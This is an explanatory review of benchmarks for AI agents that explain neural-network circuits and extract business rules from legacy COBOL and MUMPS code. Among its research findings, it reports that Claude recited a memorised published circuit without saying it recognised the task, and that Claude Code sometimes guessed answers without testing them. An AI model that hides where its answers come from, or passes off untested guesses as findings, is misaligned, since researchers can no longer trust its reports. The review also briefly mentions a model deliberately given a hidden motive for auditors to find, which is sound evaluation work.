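*FIND* tests descriptions of a function's input-output behavior. To test explanations of internal steps, researchers need a network whose steps they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Huang and colleagues later did the reverse, decompiling a transformer into RASP.

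One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
frac_prevs = average of is_x over this token and all earlier ones

token          x     a     c     x
is_x           1     0     0     1
frac_prevs     1    1/2   1/3   1/2
```

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations and the order in which they depend on each other.
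2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation separately. An operation on a single token becomes a layer of neurons, and one that combines tokens becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these pieces to layers of the network.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the network's running total and connects the pieces.
6. It writes out the weights.

The compiled network has 14 numbers at each token position. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. One layer of neurons computes is_x, and one attention head takes the average. If an explainer reports that the head looks for the most recent "x", anyone can see from the program that this is wrong.

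Compiled networks are unusual, though, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a dimension. A method that works well on compiled networks might fail on a trained network, where features overlap.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make the planted networks more natural. They trained new transformers to follow compiled ones, penalising three kinds of error:

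1. The new network gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
2. It gives a different answer from the compiled network in an interchange intervention on a circuit component.
3. Its answer changes when the researchers replace the activation of a component outside the circuit with one from another input.

Gupta and colleagues added the third penalty. Without it, a network could pass the first two tests while components outside the circuit still influenced its answers. The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on RASP programs. They plot the weights for only one example, and the distribution there is much closer to that of an ordinary trained network than to that of the compiled one.

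Even here, the known circuit may be slightly wrong. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their average activations, only those in the circuit mattered, but some others also mattered when they used zeros instead. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although replacing activations with zeros is widely considered unreliable.

Tests on this collection can settle comparisons that tests on published circuits can't. Earlier tests on circuits worked out by hand found no significant difference between two automatic circuit-finding methods, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing. On 16 of the *InterpBench* networks, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC intervenes on one connection at a time, whereas Subnetwork Probing uses gradients, which estimate how small changes would affect the output. The special training had made the gradients very small, which may have put Subnetwork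 Probing at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have on ordinary networks. Another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients don't put all such methods at a disadvantage.

Researchers still depend on these networks. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say they know of no established way to get provably correct circuits for real transformers. They used *InterpBench* to train and test a network that predicts which connections belong to a circuit. They also trained 30 more planted networks to enlarge the collection, but only 8 passed their quality check.

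### Explaining the parts of a known circuit

After a circuit is found, someone still has to explain what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits from *InterpBench*, with 163 components in total. The researchers traced each component back to its RASP variable, described its role and gave it one of five labels, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a particular token.

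Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it looks at the activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal. If the result contradicts the proposal, it tries again, making at most three attempts in total. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models.

| Model | Correct role labels | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
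|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest part to get right. Of the 163 components, 72 are "mappers", so an agent that always gave this label would be right 44% of the time. Two judge models scored each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the researchers kept the lower score. Qwen labelled two-thirds of the components correctly, but its descriptions averaged 0.25.

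Most failures came after the agent had formed a hypothesis. People checked the agents' work on 17 components and found that the three strongest models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations. The experiments were weaker. One agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but its experiment didn't test whether the component combines that information. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code crashed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis.

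An agent can also get the right answer without testing it properly. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 others it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. Its descriptions of individual components were worse than HyVE's.

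Model rankings on planted circuits may also not carry over to real ones. The researchers tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. They worked out the roles of the circuit's ten components through their own interventions. Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanies the answer for a cause of it. One circuit with ten components is little evidence, but the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on the rankings from planted circuits.

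### Comparing agents with published research

Published studies of ordinary networks provide more realistic reference explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected six circuit analyses by human experts, each covering 8 to 64 attention heads, for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that could inspect attention patterns, see which words an activation makes more likely, and do activation patching. GPT-5 then compared the agent's descriptions with the experts'.

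The agent came close to matching the experts, but so did a much simpler baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component with no consistent gain over this baseline. One possible reason is that the score covers only the final description, so an agent gets no credit for testing its idea on new prompts.

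Some of the expert labels were doubtful. A study of Pythia-160M calls one head a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected this label would lose points, even though its description may be better.

Claude, the agent's model, had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the GPT-2 circuit that chooses "Mary", with no access to the network, it listed the circuit's heads by number and gave their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering them too. Claude's memorisation was easy to overlook because during the trial it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms and still made mistakes. For another circuit, Claude didn't recall the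 study but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

```
result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result
```

If Claude were only reciting from memory, more noise should make little difference to its scores. The scores were steady at first but fell sharply once α was above 0.7, so memory can't fully explain them. The steady scores at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because Claude may have remembered the answer or detected the real pattern despite the noise.

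### Swapping components said to share a role

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't need the experts' answers. If an explanation puts two attention heads in the same group, swapping them should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that determine what each head attends to, and separately the weights that determine what it passes on. They use the average change in the predictions as the distance between the two heads.

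A standard measure called the silhouette score shows whether the groups fit these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

```
silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)
```

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages for five of the circuits.

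| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | One-pass baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "Mary", GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Choosing "Mary", Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

All the groupings scored higher than random ones, but the experts' best score was only 0.21, and the agent's average scores were near or below zero. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree more closely with the experts' groupings for every circuit except the one in Pythia, where score and agreement were almost unrelated.

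Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept. It checks whether heads belong together but doesn't use the description of what they do, so a correct group with a false description would pass. A correct group might also fail, because two heads in different layers could do the same job on differently encoded information, and swapping their weights would then break both.

### Planted rules in old code

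Researchers can plant rules in programs too. For *AgentModernize*, one person wrote eight small systems in COBOL and PL/SQL, a database language. Each was 195 to 310 lines long, and together they contained 106 known business rules, 42 of them implicit. The agents found 98 of the rules, an average of 92.3% per system. Three of the eight they missed were in nested conditions about deadlines for repairing faults.

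Of the 115 rules that the agents reported across the eight systems, 98 (85%) were on the list, but the rest were not all mistakes. For one system they reported 25 rules where the list had 12, and many of the extra rules were plausible ones missing from the list. GPT-4o drafted the list from the code before a person edited it, and a smaller version of the same model ran the agents. If both models overlooked a rule and the editor didn't add it, the agents' omission would not count as an error. *AgentModernize* acknowledges that the programs lack the messiness of production code and that a single annotator wrote the key.

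Researchers running a trial could write the description first, as with Tracr, instead of drafting the answer key afterwards. Lin and colleagues did this to create training data for their COBOL summariser. They took 10,924 short programming tasks that came with descriptions and tests, had a language model write a COBOL program for each description, and kept the 3,764 programs that passed the tests. The same procedure could produce material for a trial. The trial would probably be easy, because only about a third of the programs passed and the model is more likely to have succeeded on simple tasks.

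### Two Medicare programs

A trial on real programs gave much worse results. Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* describes a test of Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, on two programs that the US government used to calculate Medicare payments. The hospice care program has 4,692 lines, and the outpatient care program has 18,835. The testers removed the programs' extensive comments and ran Claude Code three times on each program, with an 800-word prompt that asked for every business rule.

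Claude Code named 69% to 86% of the paragraphs in the smaller program but only 24% to 35% in the larger one. These percentages don't measure whether it explained the paragraphs, since a script that just listed the names would score 100%. One paragraph's whole description was "Sum, move, zero." In the larger program, Claude Code gave no rules in any of the three runs for a 70-line paragraph that determines whether a claim gets paid.

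The testers also audited 280 rules from the best run on the smaller program. They report 20 with meaningless descriptions, 7 attributed to the wrong place or year, and 11 with a missing condition. In the clearest example, the code calculates a rate only if a claim has between 1 and 31 units of care:

```
IF BILL-UNITS2 > 0
   IF BILL-UNITS2 < 32
      COMPUTE WRK-PAY-RATE2 ROUNDED =
         ((98.19 * BILL-BENE-WAGE-INDEX) + 44.72)
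```

Claude Code's description included the upper limit but omitted the lower one. With a wage index of 1, a program written from that description would calculate a rate of $142.91 for a claim with no units of care, whereas the original program skips the calculation.

Repeated runs also gave different results. On the larger program, Claude Code reported between 140 and 226 rules. The longest list had the most errors, including nine wrong dollar amounts, such as a threshold of $3,325 that should have been $3,825. A reader would have to look up the figure to notice such an error.

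The testers have a commercial interest in these results. Rosenbaum is the chief technology officer of Swimm, which sells a rival tool that extracts rules by conventional code analysis and uses a language model only to put them into words. Swimm ran its own product on the same programs, did the audit itself and reported 100% coverage and accuracy. The comments it removed could have served as an independent answer key, but Swimm does not report comparing the results with them. The quoted code does support the example of the missing condition, and anyone can download the original programs and repeat the test.

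Rosenbaum concludes that the gaps are a structural limitation, because an agent that chooses what to read next may never open some paragraphs. This limitation applies to the way the testers used the model. An engineer could instead use a parser to list every paragraph and then ask the model about each one, much as the PROOF system fills in a form for every function. This would guarantee that the model receives every paragraph, though it could still leave out a condition.

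### An independent trial on MUMPS and assembler

Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, ran a similar trial but were not selling a product that competed with the models. In *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*, Diggs, Doyle and colleagues (2024) used a health records system written in MUMPS, a language from the 1960s, and open-source programs in IBM mainframe assembler. When simply asked for comments, the models often rewrote the code, splitting one crowded line of MUMPS into several. The researchers therefore replaced each human comment with a numbered placeholder and had four language models write a comment for every placeholder.

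Experts then rated the models' comments and the originals for completeness, readability, usefulness and invented content. The models' comments generally did well against the originals, though assembler was harder. Diggs and colleagues also tried automatic measures of code complexity, processing time, and overlap with the human comments, but none tracked the experts' ratings closely.

This result is more favourable than Swimm's, but the task was much easier. A placeholder marks where each comment belongs, so the model can't skip a paragraph, and a comment on one line needn't explain a rule that spans several programs. The models were also older than Opus 4.6, so better models probably don't explain the difference. MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) still concluded that language models need human oversight when working on old code.

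### Memorised answers and simple systems

Like the "Mary" circuit, the Medicare programs are public, which weakens them as a test. The US government released the COBOL source with its comments until January 2022, so Claude may have seen the text that the testers removed. If it did, it would probably do worse on an insurer's private code. The main protection so far has been to choose examples that a model is unlikely to know. Khan and colleagues left the "Mary" task out of their benchmark and chose a Llama circuit whose description appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs.

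Changing a public example could show directly whether a model is explaining it from memory, although none of these trials did so. An engineer could replace the $3,825 threshold with $4,110 in a copy of the outpatient program, and a model that still reported $3,825 would be relying on memory. Researchers could also renumber the heads within a transformer layer, which leaves the calculation unchanged because the layer adds the heads' outputs. A model that repeats the published head numbers would then assign roles to the wrong heads. Neither change would detect a model that guesses a plausible role from the task alone.

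New examples avoid the problem of memory but are usually too simple. Each *InterpBench* network carries out one short algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same components for thousands of tasks. The largest planted system in *AgentModernize* has 310 lines, about a sixtieth the length of the outpatient program. Size matters, since Claude Code named a much smaller share of the paragraphs in the larger Medicare program. Failure on a simple planted system is therefore strong evidence against an explainer, but success is weak evidence that it would work on a real one.

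Planting something new in a real system deals with both problems. Anthropic did this when it gave a language model a hidden motive for AI auditors to uncover. An insurer could add 20 invented rules to a copy of its full system, such as a surcharge for policies that start on a Sunday, and count how many appear in the model's explanation. The rules would have to imitate the old code's style, or they would stand out. Using only 20 rules would also give a rough result. If the explanation included 18, the 90% success rate would have a standard error of about seven percentage points.
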